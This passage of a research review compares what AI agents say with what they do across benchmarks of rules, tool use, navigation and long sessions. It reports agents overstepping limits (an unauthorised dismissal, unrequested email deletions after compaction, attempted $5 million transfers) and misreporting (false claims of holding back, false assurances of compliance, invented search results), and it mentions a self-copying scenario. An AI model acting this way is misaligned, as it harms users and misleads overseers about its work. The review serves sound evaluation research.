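No model in the study completed more than 20% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. This figure is not a measure of obedience, because a model that keeps every rule still fails a task if its answer is wrong. The effect of the warnings is more informative. With its thinking mode on, GPT-5.2 completed 18.2% of the tasks without any breach, and 24.5% if breaches it corrected after a warning are ignored. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 14.8% and 34.2%. More than half of the tasks that Opus completed therefore included a breach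 it had to correct, compared with about a quarter for GPT-5.2. A company whose harness gives no such warnings would do better to choose by the no-breach figures, which put GPT-5.2 ahead.

### Knowing that a tool is needed

Li and colleagues tested the same tasks twice, comparing the tools a model said a task required with the tools it used when free to act. Their 1,076 tasks include 310 that need tools throughout, 368 that need them for some parts, and 398 that a model can do without tools, such as translating a text. Their directional gap is positive when models judge correctly but act wrongly more often than they judge wrongly but act correctly.

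The study's most striking result concerns two versions of Qwen3-235B. On tasks that need tools throughout, the ordinary version had a gap of 43 points, while the version that reasons before it responds had a gap of 2. The results on the other tasks are quite different:

| Tasks | Version | Judged correctly | Acted correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed throughout | Ordinary | 97% | 55% | 43 points |
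| Tools needed throughout | Reasoning | 96% | 95% | 2 points |
| Tools needed for some parts | Ordinary | 4% | 8% | −4 points |
| Tools needed for some parts | Reasoning | 6% | 16% | −9 points |
| No tools needed | Ordinary | 8% | 45% | −37 points |
| No tools needed | Reasoning | 25% | 18% | 6 points |

Li and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that reasoning mainly helps a model make the tool calls it has already identified as necessary. But the ordinary version named tools for almost every task, whether or not the task needed them, so it scored 97% when every task needed tools and 8% when none did. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the model could distinguish tasks that needed tools from those that didn't. The reasoning version used tools more readily in all conditions, which raised its action score by 40 points where tools were necessary and lowered it by 27 points where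 they were not.

Reasoning did not always close the gap between judgement and action either. On tasks that need tools throughout, DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, had a gap of 45 points, the largest of the 18 models. GPT-5, another reasoning model, had the largest gap in the study. On tasks that need tools for some parts, it judged correctly in 82% of cases but acted correctly in only 9%. It also recognised 94% of the tasks that need no tools, but in 39% of them it made the right judgement and still called a tool.

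These differences between what a model writes and what it does are large, but they aren't disobedience, because nobody had told the models to avoid unnecessary calls. A needless search wastes time and money, but the answer may still be right. Qwen3-Max, for instance, usually called tools on tasks that needed none, yet it answered 96% of those tasks correctly. If an operator forbids unnecessary calls, models will probably still make them often, including models that can say when a call is unnecessary.

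### Asking and stopping

MultiVerse also has 100 tasks that the agent can't complete without asking the user for something, such as the new time for a family dinner. Its prompt tells the agent to search the apps first and then ask the user "instead of guessing". In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without receiving a reply from the user. Yang and colleagues had 100 of these attempts reviewed, and in 99 the agent had made no real request. Of the attempts without a reply, 4.7% succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those with one.

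Gemini 3.5 Flash got a reply in 47.7% of attempts, the lowest share of any agent, and GPT-6 Astra got one in 96.2%, the highest. An agent could get a reply without asking the right question. Of 30 sampled first messages from Claude Fable 5, 22 asked for the missing information, while some of the others reported that the job was done with a guessed value.

An agent can follow every added instruction and still guess at missing details. In one task, a bakery customer had ordered extra bread rolls and croissants, but the request did not include the quantities. The instructions required the agent to look up the customer, stop any music, find the order file before opening it, read back what it entered, and set an alarm for the preparation. Running in the bare loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro did all of this but entered one roll and one croissant, when the customer wanted six rolls and 24 croissants.

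*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of reasons to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is the same task with a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. The change might remove a necessary detail, make two requirements contradict each other, or cause a tool to fail. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

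None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the versions they should have carried out and stopped correctly in 59.1% of those they should not have. Gemini was better at acting (90.5%) than at stopping (65.4%). Opus was the only model that did slightly better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

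The test also allows a rough comparison between answers and actions. In 131 pairs, the agent's job is to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the other 132, it uses tools only to look things up and then writes a report. Models stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that change something and 61.8% of the reporting tasks, so they stopped only slightly less often when their actions had consequences. Even that small difference may come from the scoring, because the agent had to both refuse in words and leave the records alone in a task that changes something, but only had to refuse in a reporting task. When only refusals in words are counted, the figures are 63.0% for tasks that change something and 62.0% for reporting tasks.

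The agent also showed no sign of taking extra care when it acted, although a wrong email is harder to take back than a wrong report. The comparison is limited because the two groups contain different tasks and the agent has tools in both. It therefore does not contradict the large effects that Rodríguez and colleagues found when they gave models tools and told them to act.

On tasks that change something, the agent gave a refusal in 63.0% of runs but stopped correctly in 58.5%. In the 4.5% of runs that make up the difference, it made the change and then claimed to have held back, so about 7% of the refusals were false. These false refusals were most common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of their runs on these tasks. Conversely, in 17.8% of all runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no critical action but never told the user. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures,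 although a score based only on actions would count such a run as obedient if the task was to change something.

In scenarios where the reason to stop emerged during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown the agent that reason. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

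### Long rulebooks

In most of these tests, the instructions fit on a page or two, but *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and short requests such as handling the day's unread email. The 65 tasks cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task has its own version of a handbook, with different limits and people in charge, so a model can't rely on a policy it has seen before. Code checks an average of 12.7 criteria per task, and 28% of all criteria concern things the agent must not do.

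Claude Fable 5 met every criterion in 36.2% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, the best result among 30 configurations of 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 23.5%. Allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%, which means that many of its failed runs missed only one requirement. Small failure rates add up, as they do in long runs. An agent that independently met each criterion 92% of the time would pass only about 35% of runs. The score also reflects task success as well as instruction following, because most criteria check whether the agent produced the right result.

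More reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score by three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's, and lowered GLM 5.2's by nearly three points.

In some failed runs, the agent found a rule and still broke it. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them ordered the agent by email to dismiss an employee at once. In one run, GPT-5.5 searched for written authorisation from the two people, noted that there was none, and carried out the dismissal anyway. Another handbook required a manager's approval for items above $5,000. Opus 4.8 found that the approval for a $7,500 item came from the analyst who had spent the money, but then confused the analyst with the company's financial controller in its reasoning and cleared the item. The harness could shorten long conversations but never did so in this test, so the agents did not fail because the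 handbook had been cut from the conversation.

Other agents skipped the check. A medical billing handbook required laboratory results to be no more than six months old, and the result on file was one day too old, as the date in its file name showed. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file and reported that it had followed the procedure "strictly".

Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run ended with a similar assurance, often citing the sections the agent had broken. A manager who relied on these closing reports would have thought the agents almost always obeyed. The researchers read the runs for patterns but did not measure how often each occurred. They also did not ask the models about the same rules without tools, so there is no score for answers to compare with the 36.2%.

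## What tests of navigation found

An agent moving through a building can miss its destination without ignoring its instructions, because it may misread an image, forget where it has already been or walk into a glass door. Ending up in the wrong room is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than issuing a refund above the limit. Most navigation scores also measure task success, meaning whether the agent arrived, rather than obedience.

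### How testers score a route

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent stops close enough to the target. For indoor routes, that often means within 3 metres. A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also rewards short routes. A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores:

shortest possible distance ÷ the larger of that distance and the distance walked

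SPL is the average over all runs. Neither measure checks whether the agent took the route it was told to take. For that, testers use normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW). It pairs the points on the instructed route with the agent's recorded positions, keeping both in order, so that the distances between the pairs add up to as little as possible. The score is 1 for an identical path and falls towards 0 as the paths diverge:

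nDTW = exp(−total distance ÷ (number of points on the instructed route × success distance))

Suppose someone tells a warehouse robot to go around the loading bay to the packing table, which is 8 metres away in a straight line through the bay. The instructed route runs 6 metres up one side, 8 metres across the far end and 6 metres back down, or 20 metres in total. It has four points: the start, two corners and the table. A robot that cuts through the bay has only two recorded positions, the start and the table. Each corner is 6 metres from the nearer of these positions, so the distances add up to 12 metres and nDTW is exp(−12 ÷ (4 × 3)), or 0.37.

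| Robot | Distance walked | Success | SPL | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around the bay to the table | 20 m | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Cuts through the bay to the table | 8 m | 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Goes around but stops 4 m short | 16 m | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

The disobedient robot gets perfect scores for success and SPL, while the obedient one loses more than half its SPL because its instructed route is 12 metres longer. This problem does not arise when the instructed route is also the shortest. nDTW does not measure obedience exactly either, because a robot that kept to the route except for one step into the bay would still score close to 1. To test a ban on entering the bay, the tester should check whether any recorded position lies inside it.

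Agents in real tests also get high path scores without arriving. *VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested six models on following written routes through photographed buildings. GPT-5 with a basic prompt had an nDTW path score of 38.0 out of 100, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model prompted to reflect on its choices, had 38.2. When failed runs counted as zero, GPT-5 scored 22.0 and LLaVA only 8.4. GPT-5 also had trouble stopping, as it came within 3 metres of the target in 57.5% of runs but ended there in only 38.5%.

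How close an agent must get to its target for a run to count as a success can affect the success rate as much as the choice of model. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer steered through simulated homes to find objects such as a television. The volunteer succeeded in 43% of runs if a run had to end within 0.1 metres of an approved viewing point, and in 85% if 1 metre was enough. The rate rose to 97% when the researchers also counted runs that ended with the object in view.

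### Understanding a route and walking it

*NavBench* (Qiao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has 3,200 questions about routes and 432 runs in which the model follows one. In 1,200 of the questions, the model sees images from a completed walk and picks the matching instruction from five. In another 1,000, it sees part of a walk and identifies which step of the instruction the walker completed last. The rest concern single movements and how they change the view. In the runs, the model gets a written route, sees a panorama at each stop, and chooses where to go next.

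The table gives each model's average score over the three types of question and its average success rate over three levels of difficulty. The average for Llama comes from its three separate scores, because the published average is half the actual average of those scores.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.4% | 30.1% |
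| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.3% | 25.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 39.8% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 34.0% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.3% | 20.6% |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | 29.5% | 15.8% |
| Random choice | 24.7% | 10.3% |

Qiao and colleagues conclude that comprehension and execution are strongly linked. The three best models rank in the same order on both, but there is no such link among the other five. Of those five, LLaVA reached the most targets despite coming second to last on the questions. InternVL2.5-2B matched instructions to walks better than GPT-4o (67% against 51%), yet it reached 6.9% of the medium-difficulty targets, about as many as an agent that moved at random.

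The results mainly show that a model can recognise a correctly followed route without being able to follow one. The difference between the two columns doesn't measure the gap between answering and acting, because the items are not matched and guessing is more likely to succeed on the questions. The models are also old.

*Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated driving, flying and work with a robot arm. Averaged over the three settings, all ten general models scored higher on questions about the scene than on carrying out instructions. In the driving test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the smaller GPT-5-mini on the questions (51.5 against 49.0 out of 100) but much lower on the instructions (16.8 against 31.3). Sohn and colleagues write that the GPT-5 family had the smallest difference between the two scores, but GPT-5's difference in driving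 was the largest of the ten models. With 58 tasks across the three settings and one attempt at each, a few lucky or unlucky runs could change these figures considerably.

### Answering without arriving

An agent can also answer some questions about a route to an object it never reached. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, in simulated houses and told it to find an object such as a sink. At each step, the model was asked to reply with exactly one of six action names, and it always did. It then answered multiple-choice questions about a reference route to the object, such as whether a sink or a houseplant came into view first. The model reached the target in none of the 200 runs but answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly.

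The baseline of 45.4% is the same model's score on the same questions without images, when it was given the question, the choices and the name of the room that contained the target. Random guessing would score 33.0%, and the model scored 39.0% when it was given only the choices. Images from the reference route raised its score to 57.4%, so the agent missed useful evidence by not travelling that route. Part of this increase may come from a flaw in the test, because in 69 of the 116 questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, the number of images equalled the answer.

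The agent and the baseline had totals only 0.1 points apart but did well on different questions. The baseline correctly identified 65.0% of the rooms it was asked about, compared with 46.3% for the agent, whose question prompt did not include the room's name. The agent was better at judging whether an object had gone out of view (61.8% against 36.3%). Moving around therefore changed the model's answers, and the similarity of the totals was partly a coincidence.

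The agent's failure to reach any target reflects the harness as well as the model. The harness ended a run if the agent stayed in the same position for eight steps in a row, even if it was turning around to look for the object. This rule ended 172 of the 200 runs, and the agent travelled about 1 metre on average. The prompt also told the agent to stop once it could see an object of the right type, but a run succeeded only if it ended within 1.5 metres of one particular object, so an agent could follow the prompt and still fail.

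About ten runs do look like disobedience, because the agent declared at its first step that it was done even though the target was not in view. Some of these may still have an innocent explanation, such as another sink in the same room.

### Small changes to a familiar task

Garg and colleagues' success rate cannot show whether the agent was trying to do the right thing. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores robot arms separately on intent and execution. The intent score measures whether the arm goes for the right object or carries out the right kind of movement, and the execution score measures whether it completes that step. Each scene allows several tasks, so the robot can't work out what to do from the camera image alone. For example, a scene may contain several identical objects, with an instruction to pick up the one to the left of another.

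The researchers trained nine robot models on demonstrations and then changed the tasks slightly. The table shows the average scores of π0.5, the model with the highest overall intent score.

| Test | Intent | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of task as in training | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Same instruction, objects swapped | 56.0% | 52.8% |
| Same layout, familiar words in a new combination | 38.5% | 35.7% |
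| Both changes | 36.1% | 33.4% |

Execution scores stayed within three or four points of intent scores, so poor motor control explains little of the drop. The arm usually completed the step it attempted, but it often attempted the wrong one. An older model, π0, scored 98.2% for intent on familiar spatial instructions and 0.0% when the researchers swapped the objects.

The instructions did affect the robots' behaviour. Without any instruction, π0.5's intent score on familiar tasks was only about 15%. It seems to have used the words mainly to choose which trained movement to perform. When the objects changed places, the same words could trigger a movement towards the old position.

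Answering questions better did not prevent this. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 of 20 questions about one scene correctly. Guo and colleagues then added a component that produces movements and trained the combined model on the robot tasks. Its intent score was 67.9% on familiar tasks and 6.3% after the objects were swapped. The 20 questions came before the robot training, which may have damaged the model's understanding, so these results don't reliably compare what the model knew with what it did. However, mixing questions into the training did not help, and the score after the swap was below 4% in all three versions the researchers tried.

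### Clicking links and judging pages

On websites, some models act more reliably than they answer. In *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) gave eight open models plain-language scripts for testing websites. A script tells the agent where to go, for instance to click on "European University", and then asks it to judge an assertion, such as that the page has links containing a certain word. The study measures the two kinds of step separately for each model.

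Most of the accuracies appear only in charts, but they can be calculated from the published standard deviations, which equal √(p(1 − p)) for an accuracy of *p*. For Qwen 3 14B, the results match the figures stated in the text. The calculation assumes that a model was right more than half the time, so the table leaves out two weak models that may not have been.

| Model | Navigation steps | Assertions |
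|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | over 99% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 75% |
| Devstral 24B | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 78% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | could not navigate | 91% |

The two small Qwen 2.5 models clicked through the sites almost without error but misjudged about a fifth to a quarter of the assertions. Qwen 3 14B and DeepSeek R1 were better at judging the assertions than at clicking through the sites.

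The navigation figures may be too high, because the check on each click relied partly on the agent's own report that it had succeeded. Salva and Taguelmimt saw agents report success after a wrong click. A wrong click could also leave the agent on the wrong page and spoil the next assertion. To limit this problem, the researchers added 29 scripts that contained only an assertion. Some assertions were also ambiguous. When asked whether a term appeared four times, some models took this to mean exactly four and others at least four.

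The two kinds of step are not matched pairs either, but the results suggest why which kind is harder can differ between websites and buildings. On a website, clicking a named link takes little planning, while judging a page means reading all of it. In a building, the agent has to work out each move from a changing view, which may be harder than answering a question about a single image.

### Frontier agents in 2026

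Many of the weak results above come from small or old models. A July 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, later revised, tested fourteen frontier models in simulated buildings. Each agent had one tool that returned a single forward-facing image and another that moved the agent forward, turned it or ended the run. The researchers provided no map and no navigation training, although the developers may have trained the models on similar tests.

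The table shows results for seven of the models on 100 runs per test. In R2R-CE and RxR-CE, the agent has to follow written routes, and in HM-EQA it answers questions after exploring a building.

| Agent | R2R-CE routes | RxR-CE routes | HM-EQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 29% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 45% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 | 57% | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 67% | 77% |
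| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 89% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 74% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 79% | 79% |
| Human tester | 94% | 83% | 87% |

The best systems trained specifically for navigation that the researchers list reached 77.4% on R2R-CE and 76.5% on RxR-CE. Those figures cover the full tests rather than 100 runs, so a small lead means little. Still, general models are now at least close to specialised ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better than the human tester on RxR-CE.

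The difference between questions and routes also shrinks as the models improve. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 29 points higher on the questions than on R2R-CE, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4 points lower on the questions. A large difference in an older model is therefore poor evidence of a lasting divide between answering and acting. The comparison is rough, because the items differ and the agent must move around before answering the questions. The main results include success and SPL but not how closely the agent followed the instructed path, so an agent that took a shortcut would count as a success.

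### Which failures are disobedience?

One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments shows how much a navigation score can depend on how the model moves. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, reached 5% of the R2R-CE targets with the basic controls and 43% when it could instead choose from a list of suggested points to walk to. The instructions were the same both times, so most of the gain must come from easier movement or from the wider view that came with the suggestions. The same change made almost no difference for Claude Fable 5.1.

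Memory and spatial reasoning account for many other failures. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was going in circles in 106 of the 131 errors they examined, although the prompt still contained a record of its earlier moves. They also let the agent ask a second model for advice when it got stuck, and it completed 52% of 25 routes chosen because every open model had failed on them. Some of this improvement may be luck, since a second try at such routes will often go better. But the advice included suggested moves, which the agent could evidently follow. It seems to have had more trouble working out the next move from a long instruction than following a short one.

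A closer look at one run of R2R-CE by Claude Opus 5.5 gives a similar picture for a frontier model. It failed on 18 of the 100 routes. A separate copy of Opus 5.5 reviewed the logs and images, and no person checked its conclusions:

- In seven cases, the agent chose the wrong object or opening. Told to find glass information panels, it settled on the first glass display case it saw.
- In five, it took roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place.
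- In four, it failed to find a landmark and searched ever further away.
- In two, an obstacle held it up. The movement tool reported every step as carried out even when the agent was stuck, and on one route the agent faced the same doorway for more than 100 moves.

Only a few of these cases come close to disobedience. On one route, the agent reached a dead end, abandoned the left turn in its instructions and went to a doorway with an exit sign that it had seen at the start. It had taken the instruction into account but departed from it, apparently because it could no longer find a way to follow it.

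The agent was also fairly open about its failures. In 15 of the 18 runs, it ended by saying that it could not confirm it had arrived, and in two it said it had not arrived. It claimed success only once. The office agents with long handbooks, by contrast, nearly always said they had followed the rules.

To identify real disobedience, a tester has to compare each move with what the agent believed at the time. *NavBench*'s review of 100 failed runs includes a category for such cases, in which the agent's written plan fits the instruction but its next move does not fit the plan. A robot that writes "go around the loading bay" and then drives into it belongs in that category if it could see where the bay was and its controls worked. A robot that drives into the bay because it mistakes it for a corridor has also broken the rule, and the action score should count this, but a sterner instruction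 is unlikely to help.

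## Causes in the prompt, the tools and the length of the task

A gap between a model's answers and its actions does not by itself show which difference between the two situations caused it. Many possible causes lie outside the model, in the wording of the request, the tools, the harness or the length of the session. A tester can find them by changing one of these at a time.

### Describing a situation and being in it

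Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise a common kind of safety test, which describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model what it would do. They argue that this differs from an agent's work in four ways:

- Inputs: a questionnaire states the relevant facts, while an agent has to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
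- Outputs: a questionnaire usually offers a few prepared answers, while an agent puts together its own series of tool calls, each of which may look harmless.
- Interactions: a questionnaire ends after one reply, while an agent sees the result of each step and reacts to it.
- Internal processing: a harness prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory, so it may reason differently about the same facts.

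In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would see colleagues arranging lunch, an email announcing the new version and a folder of deployment instructions, and nobody would ask it whether to copy itself.

The argument is a good reason not to assume that a model that answers well will also act well. It does not show that actions will be worse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary. Some of that evidence is about ability rather than instruction following. For example, a simple harness raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Most comparisons of chatbots and agents also change all four factors at once, so they can't show which one caused a gap.

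Inconsistency can appear even when most of these differences are absent. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 pairs of two-option questions for *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. The first question in a pair might ask whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The second puts the model in charge of summer camp activities and asks whether it will organise an individual obstacle course or a team challenge. The researchers call the second answer a "deed", but the model only picks an option in text, without tools or feedback.

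GPT-4 Turbo's two answers matched in 76% of pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 66% and Llama-2-7B-Chat's in 49%. Random choices would match in 50%. All twelve models in the study are old. To check whether chance or phrasing was responsible, the researchers repeated and reworded samples of 50 questions of each kind. The models mostly kept their answers with random variation turned off. Inconsistency remained about as common when the researchers wrote new situations for 50 of the pairs.

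Some of the mismatches are reasonable. Someone can believe that children should learn to compete and still plan team games for one afternoon. In the economics questions, a model may know the definition of GDP but lack the skill to do a calculation correctly. No one had given the models a rule to follow, so GPT-4 Turbo's 24% mismatch rate does not measure disobedience.

The study still matters for testing agents because it shows that a model's answer can change when the question moves from the general to a particular case, even before any tool is involved. If a support model says that refunds above $100 need approval but then answers wrongly in text about the $180 coffee machine, the refund tool can't be the cause. A tester can check for this by asking the model about both the rule and the exact case before running the task.

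Correcting a model's answers to one kind of question may not correct its answers to the other kind. When Xu and colleagues trained models to reverse their answers to one kind, the models' answers to the other changed much less, and a substantial share moved in the wrong direction.

### How one verb can decide whether a model acts

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B programming tasks and a tool for writing files. The model called the tool when a request began with "write", but replied in text when the researchers changed that word to "discuss". They collected 500 such pairs of requests for each of seven open models, keeping only pairs in which changing the verb had this effect. The pairs therefore show that a single verb can determine whether a model calls a tool, but not how often it does.

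The researchers also removed parts of Qwen3-8B's prompt to see what made it more likely to call a tool. The table shows the average probability that its reply opened with a tool call. "Neutral verbs" are words such as "handle" and "process", and "call format" is the part of the prompt that explains how to write a call.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral verb | Verb such as "discuss" |
|---|---|---|
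| Role, tool description and call format | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and call format | 95% | 41% |
| Call format only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Role and tool description | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The call format makes the model tend to act, and the tool description helps it avoid acting when a request only needs a reply. Part of the description's effect comes from making the prompt longer, since filler of the same length also helped somewhat. The measure misses tool calls that the model makes after first explaining itself.

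A model that replies when asked to "discuss" a function is following the instruction. So if only one version of a test tells the model to act, as in Rodríguez and colleagues' comparison, the verbs may cause part of the gap. Because the call format also affects results, the same model may get different action scores in two harnesses that explain tool calls differently.

### Tools that stop a model from answering

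A tool can change what a model does even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They then asked the same questions while offering a related tool that could not answer them, such as one for looking up current astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%, with large differences between models:

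| Model | Correct without tool | Correct with tool | Called the tool | Correct with tool and added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

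Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but still failed to answer most of the questions. Without a tool, it correctly named the anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss.

The last column supports this explanation. The researchers added four sentences to the system prompt, saying among other things that tools are optional and do not limit which questions the model may answer. The overall share of correct answers rose to 88.0%, which recovered about 70% of the loss. But the added sentences also reduced GPT-OSS 20B's rate of tool use on questions that needed the tool, from 94.4% to 72.4%.

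Llama's results need a different explanation because its difficulty wasn't limited to irrelevant tools. It called the irrelevant tool for most questions. When a question did need a tool, Llama always called it, but it answered only 35.0% of these questions correctly. The researchers ran each question once per condition and had a Gemini model judge the answers, so small differences between models mean little.

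As a result, a company's answer score from a plain chat can overstate how well a model answers once it has tools. A support model that explains the returns policy well in a chat might refuse to do so once it has a tool for looking up orders. The same habit could also raise its action score, because a model that acts as if it can only look up orders is unlikely to pay a forbidden refund. Testing the model on harmless questions and permitted tasks reveals the problem.

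### Output formats that block tool calls

Companies often require an agent's output to follow a fixed format so that other software can read it. The usual choice is JSON, which arranges information into named fields. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated a working agent that had stopped using its tools after its developers switched on such a requirement. They tested seven models on tasks that needed outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate, under three conditions:

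| Condition | Six open models | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, free format | Called tools in 100% of runs | Called tools in 100% of runs |
| Tools, required JSON format | Called tools in 0% of runs | Called tools in 100% of runs |
| No tools, required JSON format | Mostly produced valid JSON | Produced valid JSON |

The first and third conditions show that the models could use tools and follow the format separately. Each model had only five runs per condition, but a change from every run to none, repeated in six models, is unlikely to be luck.

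The researchers traced the cause to the software that runs the model. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To guarantee valid JSON, the software blocks every token that would break the format. Qwen models open a tool call with a marker that would break it, so the software blocks the marker no matter how high a probability the model gives it. This also explains why it didn't help to make tool calls compulsory or to train the model further on 6,000 examples.

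The researchers inspected the block only for the Qwen format in one software package, so it is a likely but untested explanation for the other open models. They also suggest that models may give the format priority over using tools, but the block alone is enough to explain the missing tool calls. GPT-5.4-mini may have been unaffected because OpenAI's software applies the format only to the final reply.

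Some of the blocked models produced output that hid the missing search. Qwen3.5-122B filled in a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", although it had run no search. In other cases, the output included a field marking a search as needed. The model could not have made the call in these cases, though the output can look like a failure to act on a correctly identified need.

In the same setting, an agent would get a perfect action score in a test of forbidden actions and zero in a test of required ones, such as identity checks, because it makes no tool calls. Li, Zhang and Lv restored the calls by running the model twice, first with tools and no required format, then with the format and no tools. This raised tool use from 0% to 100% of runs but added an extra round.

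### Rules that disappear from long sessions

When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the harness usually has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Summer Yue, who had asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for her permission, blamed compaction for the loss of her emails. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues recreated her request with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

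The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule, but in only two of the 25 where the summary kept it. Restating the rule after the same summaries reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that most of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems call for decisions and next steps. If the summarising model invents a plan, the agent can't tell that plan from an established fact.

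Wang and colleagues also compared answers with actions for six rules, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf. In the agent test, gpt-oss-120b had tools and could give any response. In the multiple-choice test, it chose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it. The full histories were about 100,000 tokens long.

| What the model had before the request | Multiple choice | Agent test | Gap |
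|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 43.3% | 27.8% | 15.5 points |
| Full history, rule near the start | 66.0% | 73.4% | −7.4 points |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49.3% | 31.8% | 17.5 points |
| The same kind of summary, then the rule | 97.0% | 99.7% | −2.7 points |

When the agent had only the summary, it followed the rule in 31.8% of cases, hardly more often than if the user had never stated it. When the researchers added the rule after the summary, the agent followed it in 99.7% of cases. The model could therefore follow these rules while using tools, as long as they were still in its context.

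The first row suggests that most of the 17.5-point gap after compaction comes from the form of the test, not from the model obeying less when it acts. In that row the gap was almost as large, although the model had no rule to break. When a model without the rule answers a question with two options, it still picks the obedient one almost half the time. But if someone asks it to email Sarah and it has an email tool, it will usually send the email, even if the rule forbids that.

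The model scored higher in the agent test (73.4%) than in multiple choice (66.0%) when the rule was still in the full history. This advantage is uncertain because the 73.4% leaves out responses that the judge could not classify. If all of those were breaches, the agent score would be 62.7%, below the multiple-choice score.

The difference between 73.4% and 99.7% doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the second figure comes from a much shorter text in which the rule is also directly before the request. Length probably matters, since *Slipstream* (2026) cites research in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as texts grew, even though they still contained the necessary information. In a multiple-choice test with more rules, a rule at the start of the full history made almost no difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 45.7% with the rule and 44.5% without it.

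Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of length more directly. GLM-5.1 never breached the rule when it was in a full history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, breaches occurred in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced the rate to zero. This shows that deletion alone can cause breaches, but a 5,900-token history is too short to show what happens in sessions many times longer.

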